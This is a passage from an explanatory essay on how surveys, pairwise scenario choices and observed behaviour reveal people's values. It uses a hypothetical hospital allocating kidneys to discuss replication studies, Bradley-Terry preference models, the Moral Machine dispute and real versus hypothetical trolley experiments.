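The researchers reasoned that if people lack reasons for a value, analysing why they hold it should change how they rate it. Someone who has already worked out the reasons should discover less, and so change their rating less. In the first experiment, participants who analysed their reasons did change their ratings. In the second, this happened only when the researchers had not given them supporting reasons beforehand, which suggests that missing reasons caused the change. A third experiment found the effect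 across people with a range of characteristics.

Later work found that values are also easier to change by argument when people have few reasons to support them. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some participants build a case for equality or rebut objections to it. A message attacking equality then persuaded them less than it persuaded people who had not prepared. So if Ana rates equality at 6 in a survey and then hears a strong argument for giving kidneys to the most productive citizens, her rating may not predict her view afterwards.

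The hospital shouldn't always ask for reasons before it records a rating. In Maio and Olson's third experiment, high self-monitors, people who adapt their behaviour closely to what a social situation calls for, gave ratings after analysing their reasons that predicted related attitudes less well than their earlier ratings did. These people may have settled on reasons that sounded good and adjusted their ratings to match. The analysis didn't have this effect on other people. These results fit the view that people partly construct their answers when asked, but a newly constructed answer isn't always better than the earlier one.

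### The disputed effect of distance

A survey about kidney allocation usually asks about unknown patients at some unspecified time. Construal level theory holds that people think more abstractly about things that are far away in time or space, happen to someone else, or are unlikely to happen. This distance should lead people to rely more on principles, which are abstract, and less on the details of a case. Ben might insist on strict waiting order for a policy that starts in ten years, but waver when tomorrow's patient has two small children.

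Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008), in *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, reported this pattern in moral judgments. Participants judged wrongdoing more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, from a distance. The stories included details meant to soften the judgment. In one, a brother and sister had sex but used contraception and agreed to do it only once. *Manipulating the odds* describes a related study by Eyal and others, which measured people's values and then asked what they would do in eleven hypothetical situations. People's intentions matched their values more closely when the situations were set in the distant future. If that held generally, abstract questions would overstate how much principles guide people in the situations they actually face.

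Other researchers have struggled to reproduce these results. Gong and Medin (2012), in *Construal levels and moral judgment*, ran four experiments and found the opposite effect, with people judging more extremely when they thought concretely. Žeželj and Jokić (2014), in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*, tried to resolve the conflict by testing students in Belgrade.

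- **Time.** On a scale from −5 (very wrong) to +5 (completely acceptable), students gave the same acts an average of −2.44 if they would happen the next day and −2.32 if they would happen the next year. Pooling the data with those from Israel and the United States, 210 people in all, also showed no effect.
- **Person.** Students judged acts more harshly from someone else's point of view than from their own, at 3.91 against 3.47 on a five-point scale of wrongness. This agreed with the original finding.
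- **Abstract thinking.** Some students first explained *why* they should stay healthy, to make them think abstractly, while others explained *how*. Those who had thought concretely then judged more harshly, as Gong and Medin had found.

The evidence for the theory's basic mechanism is also weak. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) tested 11,775 participants in 78 laboratories to see whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Distance in time had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04, compared with 0.55. Unlikely events had almost no effect. Social distance had an effect opposite to the one predicted, but it disappeared when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the measure. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) reports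 that 19 of 20 published studies from this field failed to replicate with larger samples.

The theory still has defenders. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary on the 78-laboratory project, criticises the project for inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing manipulations of distance. It also reports a new study that did find an effect of time. These criticisms may explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it they would have to account for a more than tenfold drop in the effect of time. They also don't address the separate failures to replicate the moral findings.

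The hospital therefore has little reason to discount a survey answer merely because it concerns distant patients. It should be more careful about point of view, since people judged the same acts more harshly from another person's perspective. "What should the surgeon do?" and "What would you do?" may therefore get different answers. Specific cases can also change people's minds simply because they contain more information, regardless of how distant the cases are.

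### Pictures, dilemmas and stories

Researchers can fix some of these faults without giving up questions. *In Search of Value Literacy* (Satterfield, 2001) argues that people have more to say about environmental values than surveys let them express. Someone asked directly what a forest means to them may give an empty reply, particularly if the meaning is moral or spiritual and they have never put it into words.

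Satterfield tried three kinds of prompt on volunteers recruited through a student newspaper. Some read a passage for or against logging, written in either a mild or an angry tone, and described their emotional response. Others had to resolve a conflict over a rare pine whose bark could send half of lymphoma and leukaemia patients into remission, although harvesting it would wipe out the species. The rest saw a photograph of a person in an old forest or on logged land and wrote a story about what that person thought and felt. Satterfield and a graduate student then sorted the values people expressed into 25 categories, agreeing about 80% of the time. They counted each category at most once per person.

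| Prompt | Participants | Categories per person | People who mentioned spiritual value | People who mentioned rights or equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of old forest | 32 | 3.16 | 25 | 1 |
| Photograph of logged land | 35 | 2.06 | 7 | 6 |
| Conflict over the pine | 48 | 1.98 | 0 | 34 |
| Mild passage against logging | 15 | 3.20 | 3 | 1 |
| Angry passage against logging | 15 | 2.20 | 3 | 5 |
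| Mild passage for logging | 16 | 1.94 | 1 | 7 |
| Angry passage for logging | 14 | 2.57 | 0 | 7 |

The conflict prompt had the most participants, 48, but drew out only nine categories, the fewest of any prompt. Almost three quarters of what they expressed concerned rights and equity or the health of ecosystems. None of them mentioned spiritual value, while 25 of the 32 people asked about the old forest did. Making people face a trade-off therefore seems to narrow the range of values they express, because they concentrate on the considerations that decide the dilemma. If the hospital opened its interviews by asking which of two patients should get a kidney, it might never hear that some families find comfort in knowing a relative's organ went to a child.

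Satterfield concluded that uncontroversial prompts bring out more values. Her results support this only partly, since the angry passage for logging brought out more values than the mild one, and the groups who read the passages were small. A photograph of ancient trees can also inspire awe, so it is unclear whether those 25 people were expressing something they already valued or responding to the picture. Their stories were about an invented person, whose feelings may differ from their own. Without a comparison group that answered ordinary survey questions, the study can't show how much the prompts added.

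Respondents can also invent the situation themselves. For *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) asked people in the United States to write a short story about how personal chatbots might affect someone's life or society. The story had to have a setting, characters and a plot, and be at least 1,000 characters long. Writers then explained in at least 50 words why these effects mattered and how they related to their own values. The researchers dropped 15 stories on other subjects, and 14 writers withdrew after being contacted about stories that a detector had flagged as AI-written, which left 106 stories.

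Of these, 44% described benefits to individuals and 38% described harms to them. Only 5% described benefits to society, while 25% described harms to it. A writer could welcome chatbots as personal help and still fear their effect on everyone else. A single rating of chatbots would not separate these two views. Some concerns, including the decline of religion and a falling birth rate, came up only once, and a researcher listing values in advance could easily have left them out.

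The explanations also showed what people meant by general words. Several people wrote about human connection, and their stories showed what they feared losing, such as the ability to talk to other people or the care that goes into a crafted object. If Ben wrote about a transplant that went wrong, the hospital could learn whether his concern about "fairness" is that rich people jump the queue or that doctors refer some patients late. But Kieslich and colleagues, like Satterfield, did not compare their method with direct questions. They also did not test whether the values people gave would predict later judgments.

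### What abstract questions do well

All this takes time and money. The crowdworkers in Jakesch and colleagues' survey took a median of 8 minutes and earned $2.80 each, even with the specific scenarios included. Writing a chatbot story and answering questions about it took an average of 45 minutes and cost $9.75 per person, and researchers then had to read and code every story. A hospital that wants answers from thousands of people in every region it serves can afford short questions much more easily. Satterfield herself grants that there is often no substitute for the efficiency and statistical rigour of surveys.

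Lists also remind people of things they care about but wouldn't think to mention. Only 2% of the PRISM respondents asked for privacy in their own words, whereas more than 60% of Jakesch and colleagues' public sample put it in their top five when choosing from a list of 12 values. The samples and questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but very likely more than 2% of the PRISM respondents cared about privacy. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale warn that the PRISM answers reflect what came to mind first, and that people may leave out features they take for granted.

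A general answer can also cover cases that no one has described yet. If Ben says that a patient's income must never count, the hospital can apply that to a patient whose circumstances aren't in any of its scenarios. Some priorities seem to hold across situations. Jakesch and colleagues found that all three groups put privacy ahead of performance in all four settings. For that pair, the abstract question fell short because it didn't make people choose between the two. A general question that did might have been enough, with little need to describe the setting.

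Defenders can add that specific cases bring in details that ought not to matter. A photograph of a tired young mother might persuade people to give her a kidney, for example, and a question about parents in general avoids that influence. Satterfield's results show how strongly a prompt can affect what people express, since only one of 32 people who saw the old forest mentioned ecological sustainability, compared with 13 of 35 who saw logged land. But it would be odd to call the difference between a forest and its destruction irrelevant. To test the defenders' argument, researchers would need to change only a detail that respondents themselves agree should not count. None of these studies did that, so the claim that abstract answers are less biased is reasonable but has little direct evidence. Abstract questions are also sensitive to their own wording.

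### Wrong answers and incomplete ones

An abstract answer is wrong if it conflicts with the judgments the person would make about particular cases after careful thought, and incomplete if it fits those judgments but doesn't determine them. The hospital can add to an incomplete record but should replace a wrong one.

When questions leave out trade-offs or use ambiguous words, the answers are mostly incomplete rather than wrong. Someone who values both fairness and accuracy can choose accuracy for a clinic and fairness for a bank without contradiction. Similarly, two people who want truthfulness but disagree about expert consensus have both answered correctly. The error comes when a developer treats a general ranking as a rule for every system. Jakesch and colleagues reported their results by group, so the figures don't show how many individuals departed from their own earlier priorities.

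Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for a gap between what people asked for and what they chose. They checked 50 PRISM conversations and found two in which a user picked the reply with the most factual errors. But users were not always aware of the errors, so someone who values truth could still have made these choices.

Maio and Olson's experiments come closest to showing that abstract answers are wrong, because people changed their ratings after a little thought. But the change doesn't show which rating was better, and high self-monitors' earlier ratings predicted their attitudes more accurately. An effect of distance would be the strongest reason to distrust abstract answers, since it would push many people's answers in the same direction, but replications have largely undermined the evidence for it.

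The hospital could test Ben's answer by showing him a case where his principle has a result he didn't expect. He said that whoever has waited longest should come first, but the patient who has waited longest would probably live only three months after the transplant. If Ben adds an exception for patients who would gain very little, his first answer was incomplete. If he decides that waiting time should never have mattered, his first answer was wrong. If he finds the case painful but keeps the rule, his abstract answer was a better guide to his values than his first reaction to the patient.

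## Choices between described cases

Ben's painful case, in which the patient who had waited longest would live only three more months, was a single scenario choice. It could show whether his rule had an exception, but not how many months the patient would need to live for Ben to apply the rule. Researchers find exchange rates like this by giving people dozens of cases with different trade-offs and fitting a statistical model to their choices.

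### From choices to weights

The usual model comes from the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives each patient a score, u, by multiplying each of the patient's features by a weight and adding up the results. The chance that a respondent chooses patient A over patient B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

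Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises this to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. These probabilities come from the first section's formula for error-prone choice, applied to two options, with β absorbed into the weights.

Suppose Ana's weights are 0.10 for each year of life gained, 0.15 for each year waited and 0.40 for each dependant.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
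|---|---|---|
| Life-years gained | 20 × 0.10 = 2.00 | 10 × 0.10 = 1.00 |
| Years waited | 1 × 0.15 = 0.15 | 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 |
| Dependants | 0 × 0.40 = 0.00 | 1 × 0.40 = 0.40 |
| Score | 2.15 | 1.85 |

A scores 0.30 higher than B, so Ana should choose A about 57% of the time. In practice, researchers know her choices but not her weights, so they use a computer to search for the weights that make those choices most probable. If she kept choosing B in pairs like this one, the estimated weights on waiting and dependants would rise, or the estimated weight on life-years would fall.

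The ratio between two weights shows how much of one feature offsets a given amount of another. For Ana, a year of waiting counts as much as one and a half years of life, so four years of waiting balance six extra years of life. The larger the weights are overall, the more consistently she chooses. Doubling all three would not change the ratios but would raise her chance of choosing A from 57% to 65%. Developers of language models fit the same kind of model to people's choices between pairs of AI responses.

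### Different values behind the same choices

Good predictions don't guarantee that the model has identified the right values. Suppose that every patient in the hospital's survey would gain half the years remaining until they turn 80. Patient A, who would gain 20 years, is then 40, and patient B, who would gain 10, is 60. Ben agrees with Ana about waiting and dependants, but he favours youth as such and gives no weight to years of life gained. He gives 0.05 points for each year a patient is under 80. A therefore gets 40 × 0.05 = 2.00 points for youth and B gets 20 × 0.05 = 1.00, the same points Ana gave them for life-years. Ben's and Ana's total scores will match for every pair, however many the survey includes.

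Pairs in which the older patient would gain more years would separate the two. Researchers often draw each feature at random, independently of the others, to produce such pairs. But this only separates features they have thought of. Ana's 0.40 for a dependant might come from care for the children or from a wish to reward parents for raising them. To find out which, the hospital would have to add another feature, such as whether a relative could look after the children.

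Some people don't choose by adding up points. A respondent might always choose whoever has waited longest and use the other features only to break ties. A weighted sum with a very large weight on waiting may predict this respondent's choices almost perfectly, but it would still imply that enough extra years of life could outweigh a longer wait, which the respondent would deny.

### Comparing policies instead of patients

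The hospital might care less about who wins a particular pair than about what its policy achieves over a year. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that questions about individual patients confuse means with ends. They asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the results of hypothetical policies for allocating donor hearts in the United States. Each policy had six results:

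- the average years of life gained per donor
- the share of untransplanted patients who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from deprived areas
- the transplant rate for patients who are hard to match biologically
- the average distance a heart travels

In one comparison, the second policy gained 0.7 more years of life per donor and prevented 692 deaths a year on the waiting list. It also gave 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from deprived areas. Respondents could choose either policy or answer "too close to call".

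The procedure starts with every possible set of six weights that add up to 1. If a respondent prefers the second policy, the procedure rules out weights that clearly favour the first. The next question splits the remaining weights through the middle, so either answer eliminates many of them. After up to 30 questions, the survey switches to another procedure that is guaranteed to reach a chosen level of precision if the respondent answers consistently. Respondents needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of 40. Zilberstein and colleagues left out people who gave up early.

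On average, respondents gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. They gave 0.12 to the chance of a transplant within a year, about 0.10 to each of the two disadvantaged groups, and 0.04 to distance. When respondents judged ten further comparisons, their own fitted weights predicted 76% of their answers, or 80% excluding the comparisons they called too close.

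Thirteen respondents had also explained their choices in writing. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations along with the choices, and asked them to predict the same people's further answers. The best result was 79.2% correct, compared with 82.3% for the weights alone, a difference of only four answers out of 130. The comparisons also varied only the six listed results, so an explanation that raised a seventh consideration could hardly have improved the predictions, even if that consideration mattered a great deal to the respondent.

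Finally, the researchers trained an allocation policy to maximise utility under the respondents' average weights and simulated it on real data from April to December 2019. It achieved 95% of the utility possible for a planner with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients, compared with 66% for current US policy. Because the respondents' weights define utility here, these percentages measure how well each policy satisfies those weights, not whether the weights are right. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from increasing the years of life gained. The full set of weights added a little more, mainly by giving more transplants to the two disadvantaged groups.

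Questions about policy results also leave out values about how a decision is made. Someone who thinks that past drinking must never count against a patient might object to a rule that counts it, even if the rule improved all six results. The hospital would have to ask about both policies and patients to learn of such objections.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers saves time, but *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind it. People's preferences must be stable, the researchers must have chosen the right kind of model, and people's answers must contain little random error. The paper reports simulations of respondents who violated each assumption. When cases had few features, one such method recovered well after a respondent's preferences changed. With many features and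 a drastic change, choosing questions this way did no better than asking random questions, and sometimes did worse, because the later questions had been chosen using the early answers. It also lost its advantage when respondents used a very different kind of decision rule from the one the researchers fitted.

### How often people change their answers

Two studies of kidney allocation tested whether people's choices are stable enough for this. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. The analysis covers 19 people in one study and 52 in the other.

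When almost everyone agreed on a pair, individuals rarely changed their answers. On contested pairs, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18% of the time. In one contested pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work. People chose the first patient 52.9% of the time. Averages hide large differences between people, since some gave the same answer every time and others split theirs evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

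Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the changed answers. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for the pair just described. They also had to confirm each choice before it became final, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The best predictor of a changed answer was a small gap between the two patients' scores under the person's own weights, as the model predicts. If Ana chooses A 57% of the time, as in the worked example, two of her answers to that pair will differ 49% of the time.

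Precise weights are hard to estimate from these choices because people answer least consistently when the options are close, and those are the answers that show how much of one consideration they would trade for another. Easy pairs reveal little, since many different sets of weights give the same answer.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on an average of 79.6% of all possible pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The comparison is uneven because the models of different people used all their sessions, while each model of the same person used only one and so was less precise. When simulated respondents followed a fixed rule perfectly, their session models agreed only 88.6% of the time. Part of the gap between 79.6% and full agreement therefore comes from fitting a model to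 about 60 answers, and the rest suggests that people changed how they decided.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with eight patient features and up to five sessions. They analysed the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, these people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to the same person's answers in two different sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, although the correlation was weak (−0.12) and the sessions spanned only days or weeks.

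Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on two measures, how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and how similar their models stayed from session to session. People with consistent answers tended to rely on fewer features as the study went on. For the 153 people unstable on both measures, the weights shifted considerably between sessions. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people stable on both measures. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because no model can predict both answers when someone answers the same question in two ways. But in three of four tests, the errors for this group also increased with time since training, which suggests that old answers predict new ones less well as time passes.

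When people start to rely on fewer features, they may have worked out what they care about, in which case the hospital should use their later answers. Or they may have got tired and ignored part of each description, which would make their earlier answers better. The choices look the same either way, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

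The extended version of the same study includes a first step in that direction. After the fifth session, participants rated how strongly each feature had influenced them, ranked the features and could describe their strategy in words. Keswani and colleagues compared these answers with how much each feature contributed to the predictions of the participant's fitted model.

The gap between rated and fitted importance was largest among people whose answers to the repeated pairs were most stable. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people relied on very few features but still reported others as relevant. People with less stable answers used more features and also reported more, so their gap was smaller. The difference between groups was only just significant, and it did not appear in the rankings or the written strategies. Only people who completed all five sessions answered these questions,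 and they may have been unusually patient.

Suppose Ana says that life-years, waiting time and dependants all matter, but she consistently chooses whoever would gain the most years. She may be overstating the other two because they sound respectable. She may also have simplified a long, repetitive task in a way she wouldn't accept for real patients. The hospital could show her a pair of patients for whom choosing by life-years alone would pass over a parent who has waited nine years, and ask whether she stands by that choice.

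### What happens when the menu changes

A fitted model also depends on the options people had. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should save when it could not save everyone. It collected almost 40 million decisions, according to Scimex's *Expert Reaction*. Each decision was between two accidents that differed in up to nine features, including the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers used these decisions to estimate the weight of each feature. Users strongly favoured saving more people and younger people, and slightly favoured saving women.

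Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that users had no way to say that a feature shouldn't count. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States about one feature at a time. Some had to choose which group the car should save, and 87.7% of them chose women over men. Others could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did.

These results are less contradictory than they look. A person who favors women only slightly will still choose them when forced to pick between two groups that differ only in sex. The 87.7% figure therefore shows which way people lean, but almost nothing about how much they care. If the hospital asked only which of two otherwise identical patients should get a kidney, it could make a slight preference look like a public demand.

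In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues defended the Moral Machine. They argued that users who thought age irrelevant could ignore it in their choices, and that if enough users had done so, the estimated weight of age would have been close to zero. They also pointed out that Bigman and Gray's first two options mentioned killing, while the equal treatment option did not, although it could just as accurately have said that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately.

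Bigman and Gray had partly tested this by changing the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. According to Awad and colleagues, support for equal treatment then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex, and 84.7% social status. In another study, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as how many people were at risk, to one that also considered personal features.

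The Moral Machine team also let users set a slider for each feature after making their decisions, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Of the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, most still favoured the young, but equal treatment was the most common setting for sex and fitness. Users clearly contradicted their earlier choices only on social status, where they had favoured high-status people but most often set the slider to equal treatment. These users had volunteered for the extra task, and each slider started near the preference that the researchers had estimated from the user's choices, which may have encouraged agreement with those choices. The two teams' results therefore agree fairly well on sex, fitness and status, and differ mainly on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment.

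Adding options to a dilemma can also show that people dislike both of the original ones. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, added two options to each of 307 two-option moral dilemmas. One was a compromise that kept something important from both sides, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by bringing in a person whom the original options ignored. People chose one of the new options about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Almost all of the excess came from the compromises, which people chose 35 to 38% of the time, while they chose the other additions about 25% of the time, as expected by chance. In dilemmas about safety and security, people rarely chose either addition.

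A kidney can't be split between two patients, but a hospital could still compromise, for example by reserving some kidneys for the patients who have waited longest and giving the rest to those who would gain the most years of life. A survey in which people only choose between two patients can't show whether they would prefer this.

### Judging the surgeon, the software or its engineers

Respondents also need to know whose decision they are judging. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 American adults a dilemma about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. All four will die unless someone diverts the train, which would kill another miner. Each respondent read one of four versions and said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. In the last version, the questions were about programming a robot to divert it.

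| Whose decision respondents judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A robot "programmed by the company's engineers" | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot in much the same way, but approval of the robot's act fell when the story mentioned the engineers, even though the act was the same. The evidence is strongest for the difference between the two descriptions of the robot. Judgments of whether the act was permissible also clearly favored the repairman over the programmed robot, but the differences in judgments of what should happen could more easily be due to chance.

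Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming turns a tragic exception into a rule for every future case, and people may object to the rule more than to the single act. They may also object to giving such decisions to a machine at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data.

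Chen and Xie call this the *alignment target problem*. An AI system could follow the standards people apply to a human in the same position, to a machine, or to the people who design the machine, and these may differ. Earlier work they review, closer to the kidney case, found that when resources are scarce, people more often want an AI than a human to put fairness ahead of the greatest total benefit. A hospital that asks "Which patient should the surgeon choose?" may therefore get the wrong weights for its software. It should also ask how its engineers should program the software to choose.

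The experiment also shows that a record of choices can omit whether people think the chosen option is permissible. Of the 1,002 respondents, 89 said both that the train should be diverted and that diverting it was impermissible. They may have thought that diverting it was the best option available but still wronged the miner who dies. A model fitted only to their answers about what should happen would not distinguish them from respondents who supported diverting the train and thought it permissible.

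### Averages, repeated questions and better menus

One defence of scenario choices is that individual wavering matters less when a survey has many respondents. Suppose 70% of people usually favour patient A, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. A large survey would then record 0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 = 64.4% for A, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. This defence works well for a hospital that wants a common policy on cases where a clear majority favours one option.

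Averaging works less well for evenly split cases. Boerstler and colleagues note that when 52.9% of choices favour one patient and people change their answers this often, it is hard to be sure which patient the group prefers. Averaging also doesn't help with a decision aid meant to reflect one surgeon's values, and it can hide minority views. It also can't restore an option that the survey left out, such as drawing lots.

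Some changed answers may not be errors. A person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently on different days without their values changing. The software could then use a lottery for such pairs. But Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients aren't indifferent, so the hospital should find out whether a respondent sees a tie or simply can't decide.

Asking again on another day can help with this. If Ana chooses A nine times out of ten, the hospital can be fairly confident about her answer. If she chooses A five times, it should record a near tie and ask her why. Boerstler and colleagues think a single session may be enough when the answers are very clear or 80 to 90% stability will do, but not for policies on matters as serious as who gets a kidney. Repetition burdens participants, though. Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani and colleagues' study, only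 132 gave valid answers in all five sessions. The hospital could limit the burden by repeating only the close pairs.

When respondents change their answers to a repeated question, the hospital still has to decide how to interpret the change. Keswani and colleagues describe methods that give the latest choices more weight, which makes sense if people have learned something. Other methods treat inconsistent answers as random error, which makes sense if people were tired or distracted. Asking for a short explanation whenever a respondent changes an answer would help the hospital choose between the two.

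The most direct reply to Bigman and Gray's criticism is to give respondents better answer options. A survey can include ties, lotteries and compromises, and it can let people say that a feature should never count. Respondents may use these options to avoid hard choices, though in the heart-transplant study people answered "too close to call" in only 12 of the 260 comparisons used to check their weights. As Awad and colleagues' objection suggests, the wording should make the downside of each option equally clear. Instead of offering to "treat both patients equally", the hospital could offer to draw lots, and add that the kidney might then go to the patient who would gain ten fewer years of life.

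## Behaviour with real consequences

The hospital also has records of its surgeons' real choices. Economists have traditionally trusted such records more than surveys, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) note in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. What people say may not predict what they do, and they may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

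### What deeds would have to show

The argument that deeds show values better than words depends on four premises, and each has exceptions.

1. **People choose what they value.** Sometimes they only react. Someone may reply to a political post because it makes them angry, without valuing anything in it.
2. **They know what the options are.** Economists estimate how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. This assumes that workers know how much more likely such a job is to kill them. But people judge small changes in the risk of death badly, as Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*.
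3. **They can act as they intend.** Abdel Haq and colleagues give the example of people who believe that life is priceless but don't wear a seatbelt, through inattention or weak self-control.
4. **The menu includes what they want.** A surgeon who would rather draw lots can't do so if the hospital's rules require a medical reason. Similarly, social media users can choose which accounts to follow, but often can't ask for only some of an account's posts.

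Behaviour can still be evidence of values despite these exceptions. If a surgeon had accurate survival figures, enough time and the option of a lottery, the hospital could learn a good deal about her values from her choice. But it can't tell from the choice alone whether she had all three.

### One record, several sets of goals

Suppose a surgeon always gives the kidney to the younger of two patients, even when the older one would gain more years of life. At least four explanations could account for her choices.

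| What Clara wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Kidneys to go to the young | She always picks what she wants |
| Kidneys to go to the old | She always picks the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit unrelated to any goal |
| The most years of life gained | She tries to pick what she wants, but always underestimates how long older patients will live |

In the previous section, pairs in which the older patient would gain more years could distinguish Ana from Ben. They don't help here, because Clara would choose the younger patient in those pairs too.

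Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores actions by how well they serve the person's goals, and a planner p, which turns those goals into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

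p(R) = π

A planner is a rule that turns goals into behaviour. For any behaviour and any set of goals, some planner produces that behaviour from those goals, because a planner can give the same output whatever the goals are. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more records of behaviour can't by itself determine the person's goals.

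Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe a planner and its goals. The first three explanations of Clara's record are then among the simplest, since each needs little beyond a description of what she does. The fourth is more realistic, but it has to specify how far she misjudges each patient. Simplicity can't even rule out the opposite of her true goals, because reversing both the goals and the planner leaves her behaviour unchanged:

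(−p)(−R) = p(R)

This part of the argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it.

In practice, modest assumptions about human error can rule out most of the absurd explanations, such as that Clara always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and hope that a few assumptions about people's goals and mistakes will let a system learn the rest from enough data. They point out that people often agree about each other's goals and errors, so people must already share such assumptions. But behaviour alone can't supply the assumptions, and a wrong one can mislead. If Clara's mistakes all favour the young, for example, modelling them as random will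 lead to the wrong conclusion that she wants to favour the young.

The hospital could instead show Clara accurate survival figures. If she then started choosing older patients who would gain more years, that would support the fourth explanation, assuming that people serve their goals better when they are better informed. The hospital could also ask her what she was trying to achieve, assuming that she knows and would answer honestly.

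### Mice, meals and electric shocks

To find out whether hypothetical choices match real ones, researchers have given people the same moral choice in both forms. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves five. Students first completed a questionnaire with ten such hypothetical dilemmas. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to an electric shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said the five would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock, which the students learned afterwards. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said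 what they would do.

Of the students who read about the mice, 66% said they would press the button that would spare the five mice, while 84% of those in the laboratory pressed it.

Answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what students said they would do in the hypothetical mouse case, but not what they did in the laboratory. Questionnaires on empathy, antisocial traits and enjoyment of difficult thinking did not predict the real choice either. However, students who were more willing in the dilemmas to sacrifice one to save many reported less doubt and discomfort about the laboratory choice, and if they pressed the button, they did so sooner.

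Critics questioned how much this showed. The link between the dilemmas and the hypothetical mouse choice had an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link. For the real choice it was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. But Evans and Brandt compared the two links and found no significant difference between them. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that their hypothetical group was too small to settle the question.

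The students may also have doubted that the shocks were real. On average, they said they were 55% certain that no shock would come, so for many of them the choice was still partly hypothetical. But only 12 were completely certain, and leaving them out didn't change the results.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected to the deception and pointed to their own earlier experiment, which involved a real loss. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage, rather than five, lost a meal. In that experiment, the difference between what people said and what they did was in the opposite direction.

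| Harm and participants | Said they would redirect it | Did redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| Electric shocks to mice, students in Belgium | 66% | 84% |
| Lost meals for children, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Lost meals for children, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

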